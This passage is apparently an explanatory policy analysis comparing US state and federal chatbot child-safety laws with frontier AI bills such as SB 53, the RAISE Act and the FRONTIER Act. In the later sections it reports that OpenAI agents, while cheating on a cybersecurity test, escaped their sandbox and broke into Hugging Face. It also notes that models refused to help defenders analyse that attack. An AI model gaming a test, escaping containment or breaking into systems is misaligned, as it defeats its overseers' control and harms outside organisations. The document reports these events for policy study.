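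Opponents could reasonably fear that a weak law would use up political will. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was fighting a similar bill in Hawaii, told Transformer that legislators would "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected.

The final Colorado law is not clearly worse than having no law, however. Tobey and colleagues report that companies must use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, which most of the other states do not require. Companies must also take "technically feasible measures" against explicit sexual content for minors, and "reasonable measures" against replies that simulate emotional dependence. Montoya describes these kinds of harm in her daughter's case. In August the attorney general proposed rules under which compliance would depend partly on how well a company had tested and monitored its safeguards.

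Tim Remsburg also eventually opposed the bill that his stepdaughter's death prompted. Neither he nor Montoya could stop it, which suggests that a parent's support helps a bill more than a parent's opposition hurts it, at least once the sponsors have other allies.

### Three federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed different approaches. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, relies on a ban. The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, gives control to parents. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, puts the burden on companies, as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) explains.

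| | GUARD Act, as introduced | CHATBOT Act | SAFE KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main instrument** | No AI companions for under-18s | Parental consent and family accounts | Risk assessments and safeguards before children get access |
| **Other duties** | Age checks for all users; regular reminders that the chatbot is not human | Strongest safety settings by default; crisis referrals | No advertising to children; no mimicking emotions to foster dependence |
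| **Who checks** | Government, with criminal penalties for some conduct | Largely parents | Independent auditors, every year |
| **If a child is suicidal** | Penalties for chatbots that encourage suicide | Tells the parent, if the child is on a family account | Gives crisis resources and tells the parent |

None of the three imposes a general duty of care, though the SAFE KIDS Act comes closest because it makes companies look for risks themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) recommends that Congress adopt such a duty and require published safety evaluations. It notes that no federal law yet requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children.

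Each approach has a weakness in these cases. A ban on AI companions would have covered Setzer, but it would have covered Raine only if ChatGPT counted as a companion. Parental controls work best when parents suspect a problem, and Raine's father thought of ChatGPT as a homework aid. Telling parents could save a child's life, but it could also keep a teenager whose troubles begin at home from talking about them. Risk assessments depend on what the company chooses to look for, so the audits matter. All three bills focus on minors and would have done little to protect Shamblin or Gavalas, who were adults.

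The Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act in August 2026. Liu reported that bereaved parents attended, including some who blame chatbots for their children's deaths. The committee also advanced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors and limit how long companies keep memories of children's conversations. Cruz wanted to let parents choose longer memory, which he said could help with learning a language. Senator Maria Cantwell objected that unlimited memory was risky for children.

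The EFF opposes the CHATBOT Act. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls it a one-size-fits-all mandate. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, complained that the committee's bills set no enforceable rules on transparency, discrimination or personal data for people of all ages. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) noted that the Act would test whether Congress can write children's rules that survive a First Amendment challenge.

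The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that has received money from technology companies, likes the Act's parental controls but opposes bans and universal age checks. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes a setting that parents would switch on once on a child's phone or computer to tell every app that the user is underage. This would collect less data than checking identity documents, but it would miss children whose parents never switch it on. Ambrose nonetheless accepts that recent suicides show a clear need for effective regulation.

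None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and all will expire with this Congress in January.

### Child safety and the fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. SB 243 was then moving through California's legislature, and the state senate passed it 28 to 4, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. Padilla told Axios, in *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025), that he could not think of anything "more irresponsible or stupid" than the moratorium. Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose* warned that Congress could block New York's new law on AI companions.

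Cruz tried to save the moratorium by negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn. Their version would have lasted five years and exempted child safety laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics feared that companies could use that condition against almost any law. Blackburn abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

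The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz himself voted with the majority once the deal had collapsed. Child safety was also only one reason for the opposition. Governors and attorneys general of both parties had defended their states' powers, and Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law on musicians' voices. But child safety gave Republicans a popular reason to vote against something the White House wanted.

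President Trump returned to the subject with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He could not repeal state laws by order, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court and told officials to draft a federal bill to preempt them. The draft bill was not to displace state laws on child safety. That exception applies only to the bill, so the Justice Department could in principle still sue over a chatbot law, though that would be politically awkward.

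The exception probably does not cover rules on frontier AI. A law such as California's SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, protects children only as members of the public. The order also exempts state laws on data centre infrastructure and on governments' own use of AI. It allows officials to add other topics but does not name catastrophic risk. A state could require testing of powerful models in a child safety law, but it would struggle to justify tests for anything other than harm to children.

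The July vote protected frontier rules better than the exception does, because it left every state AI law in place. An exception spares the laws that parents care about most, so they have less reason to fight preemption of the others. The proposal to pair the Kids Online Safety Act with preemption offers them a similar trade.

Lawsuits may extend some of the parents' influence. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The complaints emphasise suicide, violence and risks to children, but also cite the danger of "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. Iowa's includes a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If a federal law displaced only state statutes written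 for AI, such claims might survive where they rest on ordinary consumer protection law.

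## Frontier AI laws and bills written without victims

The parents who campaigned for chatbot laws could describe what had happened to their children, but nobody can yet give such an account of the harms that frontier AI laws target, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control and kills many people. California and New York still passed frontier laws in 2025, after California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill. Congress had passed none by early December 2026, despite a summer of incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and public warnings from people who build them.

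### The bill that failed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million of computing to train, plus some modified versions of them. Probably no company had yet trained a model that large. A developer would have had to:

- write a safety protocol before training, and be able to shut the model down completely
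- test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours

Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first penalty could have reached $10 million.

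Experts told the think tank CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS's comparison of frontier rules up to June 2026. The shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", was among the most disputed parts.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, which "could give the public a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom did not cite the lack of victims as a reason to wait, and agreed with Wiener that the state should act before a major catastrophe.

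The objection about size is hard to reconcile with what Newsom did next. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which keeps the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it leaves out some developers that SB 1047 would have covered. The bigger differences were that SB 53 required much less of companies and that they opposed it less strongly.

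### The laws that passed

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts what to do instead. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) addressed the lack of victims by arguing that evidence for a law should include predictions, simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave and the history of other technologies, as well as harms already observed. They took no position on any bill but favoured transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. One of their reviewers was Deirdre Mulligan, who had suggested breach notification to Joseph Simitian in 2002.

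Wiener's second bill, SB 53, adopted much of this advice. The table compares it with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the European Union's rules for its top tier of general-purpose models, and Wiener's failed first bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office |
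| **Main duties** | Protocol, tests, shutdown, audits; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
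| **Maximum penalty** | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 1047 would have made a developer hold back a model that was too dangerous. SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a large developer say publicly how it decides what is too dangerous, and penalises it for breaking its own rules. A company with cautious rules therefore takes on more legal risk than one with vague rules. The law gives the state and the public new information, but it lets the company set most of the safety standard.

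#### New York

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. NetChoice, the tech industry's trade group, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. In *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, the group argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's crimes, add to a patchwork of state rules and compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. A similar free-speech argument defeated the risk assessments in California's design code for children's services, although those assessments required companies' opinions on lawful content rather than on weapons and hacking.

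Victims of other harms supported the bill. On 12 December 2025 more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul in favour of it, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which opposes the big technology companies and published the letter. The signatories included people who had lost children to "the harms of AI chatbots and social media". Those deaths had little to do with biological weapons or runaway models, but the parents were connected to the bill because some of the same companies were lobbying against it.

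The parents asked Hochul to sign the text without changes. She signed it that month, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the penalties by 90 percent. CSIS reports that the final version also lacked the first version's outside audits and whistleblower protections. The parents had no more control over the final wording than Tim Remsburg or Cynthia Montoya had. The law takes effect in January 2027.

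#### The European Union

European lawmakers were already negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they hurriedly added rules for general-purpose models. CSIS notes that national governments were reluctant to impose any such rules. The final Act, passed in 2024, requires most developers of these models to provide documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations also have the heavier duties in the table. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Under the code, companies should get an outside evaluation, but they can skip it if the model resembles one already considered safe or if no suitable evaluator is available.

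The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about 15 more between the two thresholds. Companies often keep their operation counts secret, so the true numbers of models are probably higher.

Europe's rules also cover much smaller harms. Under the code, a company must report a single death within ten days and a violation of fundamental rights within 15. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A suicide linked to a chatbot could fall under the European reporting duty but would not meet California's definition. A company with $20 billion in turnover could also face a much larger fine in Europe, $600 million compared with $1 million per violation in California.

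#### How long they took

SB 53 became law less than 20 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, and the RAISE Act became law about nine months after its introduction. The federal named laws in Fanarraga's sample also averaged about nine months, though state legislatures often move faster than Congress. The first interval, from harm to first bill, has no starting point because the harm has not happened. At least in California and New York, a lack of victims did not prevent or noticeably delay a law.

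### Who spoke for future victims

Only two of the four groups that usually make a victim-led law, professional advocates and sponsoring legislators, helped make the frontier AI laws. Researchers, employees of AI companies and the companies themselves also took part.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, vice-chaired another. CSIS found that many campaign groups worked on both the American bills and the European code, some with money from the same philanthropists. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve SB 1047.

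AI companies acted as both lobbyists and expert witnesses. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047. After legislators softened it, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law and endorsed SB 53. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals have failed, while those that "mirror industrial practice" have become law.

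Legislators added outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote, and the RAISE Act lost its audits too. No survivor or parent was there to argue that the audits were essential, but their absence does not fully explain which bills lost them. California's chatbot law, SB 243, lost its audits even though Megan Garcia was campaigning for it, while Illinois kept mandatory audits in SB 315, a frontier bill that its legislature approved in 2026.

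### The summer of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation until then, but it briefly considered making companies submit such models for government review before release. The executive order Trump signed in early June made the reviews voluntary. Ten days later the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and another Anthropic model, which suggests that it was willing to restrict individual models but not to impose a general rule.

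On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters he would look to a different Republican for an AI bill, the Miami Herald reported.

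In July the public learned that AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped a controlled environment and broken into outside computer systems. Other incidents involving groups of agents became public over the summer. No one appears to have been hurt. Common Dreams reports that experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, and quotes one view of the episode: "We’ve been lucky so far—the harms have been limited."

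#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the core of their draft, on 23 July. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

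The bill's sponsors had been revising it for seven weeks and had a text almost ready when news of the incident broke, so the incident did not produce the bill. Estes Kefauver likewise had a drug bill before the thalidomide scandal.

As introduced, the bill has three levels:

1. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish reports on its models and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
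2. Large developers, defined by revenue and spending on AI, must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
3. The very largest, about five companies, must also retain a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for 90. Defying such an order could cost $10 million a day. The June draft had protected whistleblowers, but this bill doesn't.

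The FRONTIER Act also requires a report on any loss of control, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer is reportable only if it happens outside a test and in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. SB 53 therefore might not have required a report on the July escape, depending on whether any deception was involved. It is unclear whether the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wrote its requirement in response to the escape or had already drafted it.

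The bill would still override state laws on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports, but it would leave other subjects, including child safety, to the states. That change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. ARI was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

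People hurt by an AI model would gain little from the bill. According to the summary on PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, the licensed assessors would be immune from most lawsuits over the harms they assess, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

### September: warnings, talks and a stall

In early September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Their warnings came shortly before Congress was due to leave for the midterm elections, and things then moved fast:

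- **10 September.** A bipartisan Senate bill might appear as early as the following week, reports Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
- **11 September.** Reuters describes the draft that senators are discussing.
- **13 September.** House Speaker Mike Johnson says Congress should "not smother American innovation".
- **14 September.** President Trump calls the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.
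- **15 September.** Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal ask for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems, citing the summer's incidents.
- **16 September.** Twenty organisations and five individuals write to the Senate's leaders. Senator John Kennedy plans to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control.
- **29 September.** The Senate negotiators say their talks have stalled. Senator Ted Cruz blocks a separate AI safety bill.

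*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the warnings "breathed new life" into several older proposals. One was a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran for a human-activated kill switch. State legislators had dropped the kill switch after SB 1047 because it had little support, so the events of 2026 changed which ideas politicians were willing to propose.

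The Senate draft went further than any American frontier law in force. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the Reuters report, which was based on two Senate aides and other unnamed sources. Developers would have a duty of care, which here means designing their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The bill would override state AI laws. Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, negotiated the draft and disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

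The five individuals who signed the letter of 16 September, which ARI (2026) published, were a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and four people from AI research and policy, two of them former OpenAI employees. None signed as a victim. The organisations that signed included Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project, which had also worked on child safety. The signatories wanted the government to set binding standards, independent auditors to check compliance, and states to stay free to go further. They welcomed recent voluntary commitments by leading AI companies to reveal more about their work, but pointed out that such promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

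Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for AI legislation before the elections as "essentially shut", and Kennedy thought a broad AI bill would be impossible before then. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer but that none had reached the floor by 17 September.

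On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed there would be no committee vote before the election. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that he was frustrated (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

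### After the stall

In October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic risks. On the same day a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The two proposals address future catastrophes and present injuries separately, as most state laws do.

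That month Politico also published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that catastrophe was imminent, and would not have required evaluators to be licensed. Safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic later promised to change that wording. Unlike the data brokers and pharmacy chains that had reshaped other people's bills, Anthropic had written a complete one.

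Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), an AP story, reports that they see the speed of AI development as a reason to act. House Democrats had planned since June to have an AI framework ready by the end of the year. The FRONTIER Act and the other pending bills expire when the new Congress begins, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can still veto whatever passes.

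### How broad are these texts?

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU top tier | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it protect?** | Everyone: broad | Everyone: broad | Everyone: broad | Everyone: broad |
| **Which harms count?** | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage and similarly grave harms: narrow | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage: narrow | Any death, rights violations, damage to infrastructure or the environment: broad | As in SB 53, but companies must also report some incidents that hurt nobody: fairly narrow |
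| **Whom does it bind?** | Largest developers, computing providers and auditors: narrow | Largest developers: very narrow | Developers of large general-purpose models: narrow | Frontier developers, at three levels: narrow |
| **Specific act or general standard?** | Both | Mostly specific | General, with a detailed code | Mostly specific |
| **Before or after harm?** | Before | Before | Before | Before |

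All four apply before anyone gets hurt, the feature that victim-led laws most often lack. They are narrow mainly because they bind few companies and, in America, count only enormous harms. Laws that began with a victim tend to cover fewer kinds of harm, but they bind more companies and count smaller harms, since a law that followed one death could hardly set its threshold at 50. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, covers only one kind of picture, but it binds thousands of websites and applies to a single picture of a single person.

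The high American thresholds are reasonable in that they keep the laws away from the everyday harms that other statutes cover and reassure small companies. But they also mean that the laws' central definition will probably never apply to any of the harms AI models have caused so far.

### Did incidents and insiders take the place of victims?

The July escape and the employees' warnings partly took the place of victims. The escape came close to a focusing event in Birkland's sense because it was sudden and public and revealed the possibility of worse harm. The employees did the naming and blaming that a victim would normally do, and with more technical authority. Within about a week of their warnings, senators were discussing a duty of care and a power to block models, which no American frontier law includes.

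Frontier AI bills had no victims behind them, so politicians risked less by opposing them. Trump could call fears of an AI takeover a hoax because no one could point to a person it had killed. His order against state AI laws, by contrast, had promised to spare child safety laws. Public support did not make up for the lack of victims. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, but in Wilson's terms the benefit is spread so thinly that few people will organise to get it.

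Victims also seem to help a bill compete for legislators' time. Stan reports that Cruz had scheduled a committee vote on a bill about catastrophic AI risks before the August recess, then cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On 5 August, with families in the room, the same committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act. Cruz may have had other reasons for cancelling the earlier vote, since the AI bill had no agreed text.

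The absence of victims does not explain the whole stall. Devoted parents back the Kids Online Safety Act, yet Rand Paul blocked it in the same way a day after Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Both causes faced a Senate where one member can stop a quick vote, a House leadership wary of regulation and an election five weeks away. The AI negotiators had also been working for months at most, a short time compared with the other campaigns.

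Victims often also give lawmakers a specific failure to correct. Elliston Berry's images stayed online for nearly nine months, so Congress set a 48-hour deadline for removing such images. The agent incidents did this to a small extent, by showing why a company should have to report an escape even if it hurts nobody. But they could not settle whether the government or private auditors should test models, or how much risk is too much. The organisations whose systems the agents broke into were victims of a kind, but they can repair the damage and return to business, and none appears to have started a campaign.

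## What the record predicts for frontier AI

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment while trying to cheat on the test. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), an account by the think tank CNAS, explains that OpenAI had given two models a cybersecurity exercise in an environment with no internet access. The models found unknown software flaws, moved through OpenAI's network to a machine that was online, and inferred that the answers were at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke in using stolen passwords and more unknown flaws. The damage was limited, and nobody was hurt.

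AI safety researchers call an incident like this a warning shot, meaning one serious enough to change policy but short of irreversible catastrophe. It is too early to know how much this one will change policy, but earlier laws offer some basis for predicting its effect and the effect of an incident that did have victims.

### Policies without publics

In *Reconsidering Policy Design*, May (1991) placed policies "with and without publics" at opposite ends of a continuum. A policy has a public when organised groups lobby over it and watch how officials carry it out, as they do with farm subsidies. A policy without a public interests mainly technical experts. Earthquake preparation is close to that end, because engineers know a good deal about making buildings safer but people at risk from earthquakes rarely organise.

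Thomas Birkland used the idea to explain why some disasters affect policy more than others. Slides on this research at MIT OpenCourseWare compare what witnesses told Congress about earthquakes and hurricanes. Right after an earthquake or hurricane, witnesses talked mainly about relief. At other times, earthquake witnesses talked mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief. A community of scientists and engineers wanted to prevent earthquake damage, but there was no real equivalent for hurricanes. Birkland also studied oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events change policy mainly where organised groups are ready to use them.

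A few years ago frontier AI policy had almost no organised public. By late 2026 it had campaign groups, worried company employees and some support from child safety organisations, as well as rich companies lobbying on their own behalf. Birkland's finding implies that an incident should now have more effect than it would have had in 2022, and should also provoke more argument about what it means.

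### Predictions for three situations

The time limits below are rough. The last column lists results that would count against each prediction.

| Situation | Timing | Breadth | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No victims and no new incident** | States can pass laws within about two years of a first bill; Congress takes much longer | Disclosure and reporting duties for a few large developers, close to what they already do | Congress creates a power to block models, or a state does so against united industry opposition |
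| **A serious incident without deaths** | New bills within days and agency rules within about a year; a new statute only if negotiators had already settled the main disputes | Rules about the failure that occurred, such as reporting escapes or checking containment | Congress passes a general duty of care within a year, or no government changes any rule within two |
| **An incident with identifiable victims** | First bill within three months, first state law within a year, federal law within about two years if the largest companies accept it | One kind of harm, user or product, unless a broad text and a capable regulator already exist | A broad law passes that nobody had drafted beforehand, or no state passes anything within two years |

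The prediction for identifiable victims is based on the most cases, and its time limits come mainly from the first chatbot laws and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Suppose an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers and four patients died. Their families would probably have a bill to support within weeks, and it would probably cover AI agents in hospitals rather than AI agents in general. If a broader bill were already close to passing, its sponsors could use the deaths to pass it instead, as Senator Kefauver did with thalidomide.

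All these times are probably too short, because most of the campaigns in this history ended in a law or came close, and the ones that failed early left few records.

### Three rules made with few or no victims

The predictions for the other two situations need separate tests, because most of the cases so far had victims.

#### Genetic discrimination

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars American health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. When Representative Louise Slaughter introduced the first bill in 1995, few people could show that an insurer or employer had done this to them. In the best-known case, which came later, the railway company Burlington Northern Santa Fe tested injured workers' blood for a genetic condition without telling them, and in 2002 it agreed to pay $2.2 million.

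Fear of discrimination took the place of victims in the case for the law. People were refusing genetic tests or staying out of medical research because they thought they could lose their insurance or their job over the results. This fear did some harm even if no insurer ever acted on a result, and it gave scientists their own reason to lobby. Francis Collins, who led the government's genome research institute, argued for the law for years alongside patient groups.

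The Senate passed versions of the bill without opposition in 2003 and 2005, but the House didn't vote until 2007, after the Democrats had taken control of it. The bill took more than 12 years to become law. The law doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and health insurers had generally said they didn't use genetic test results anyway. The long delay and narrow coverage both match what the table predicts for a rule without victims.

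#### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 fits less well. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Governments agreed on a framework treaty in March 1985, but it set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments adopted the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

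Nobody could trace any person's skin cancer to a spray can. A measurement of ozone loss and forecasts of how many extra cancers would follow if it continued served in place of victims. The ozone hole worked much like a focusing event because it was unexpected and easy to show on a map.

The protocol took 13 years from the first warning and covered only a short list of chemicals, as the table would lead us to expect. But it required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which is far more than disclosure. One reason it could go so far is that DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits. American rules looked likely, and DuPont wanted its foreign competitors to face similar limits. Substitutes for CFCs also seemed achievable. AI companies might accept binding limits if they expected rules at home and wanted foreign competitors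 to face them too, but there is no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

In case they were wrong, the negotiators also wrote regular scientific reviews into the protocol and let the parties tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. By 1990 the parties had agreed to phase out the main CFCs.

#### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, though about 140,000 people left the area. President Carter appointed a commission, which reported in October and blamed poor training, confusing controls and complacency as well as faulty equipment.

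The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) soon demanded better operator training and control rooms, and by August 1980 it had a rule requiring emergency plans for the area around each plant. Power companies knew that an accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them, so they set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, before the end of 1979. But Congress did not adopt the presidential commission's proposal to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single head.

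Frightened residents, an authoritative investigation and the prospect of a worse accident created much of the pressure for change that usually comes from victims. The case fits the prediction that agencies quickly write rules aimed at the failure that occurred. The response also depended heavily on having an agency in place. The NRC could already order changes and shut plants down, so it didn't need a new law for most of what it did.

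### The July escape as a test

No American agency has comparable powers over AI models. The federal government's main source of technical expertise on them, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to CNAS. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House was reviewing a proposal for an industry standards body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. That body would resemble the power companies' institute, but it would not be backed by a regulator like the NRC.

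The new bills came as fast as the table predicts. A day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would also let federal authorities halt a model, according to Lieu's office. Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting on 25 June, almost a month before OpenAI's announcement.

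By early December Congress had passed neither, and the Senate's talks on a broader bill had stalled. That fits the prediction, but four and a half months is too short to be much of a test. The prediction is wrong if Congress passes a general duty of care for AI developers by July 2027 without a further incident. It also overstates the incident's effect if no government has changed a rule in response by July 2028.

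#### A company as the victim

Hugging Face had the standing to campaign for legislation as a victim, as bereaved parents have done, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for rather little. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that he wanted mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not support the kill-switch bill. He also complained to Kahn and Forlini that American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack, because studying an attack looks much like preparing one. Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead, and Delangue concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions.

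*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September over the break-in, under California's law on computer access. The group is seeking a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, rather than money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the Senate hearing, suggested "if you break it, you pay for it" as a liability rule that needs no new theory of AI.

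### Does it take a disaster?

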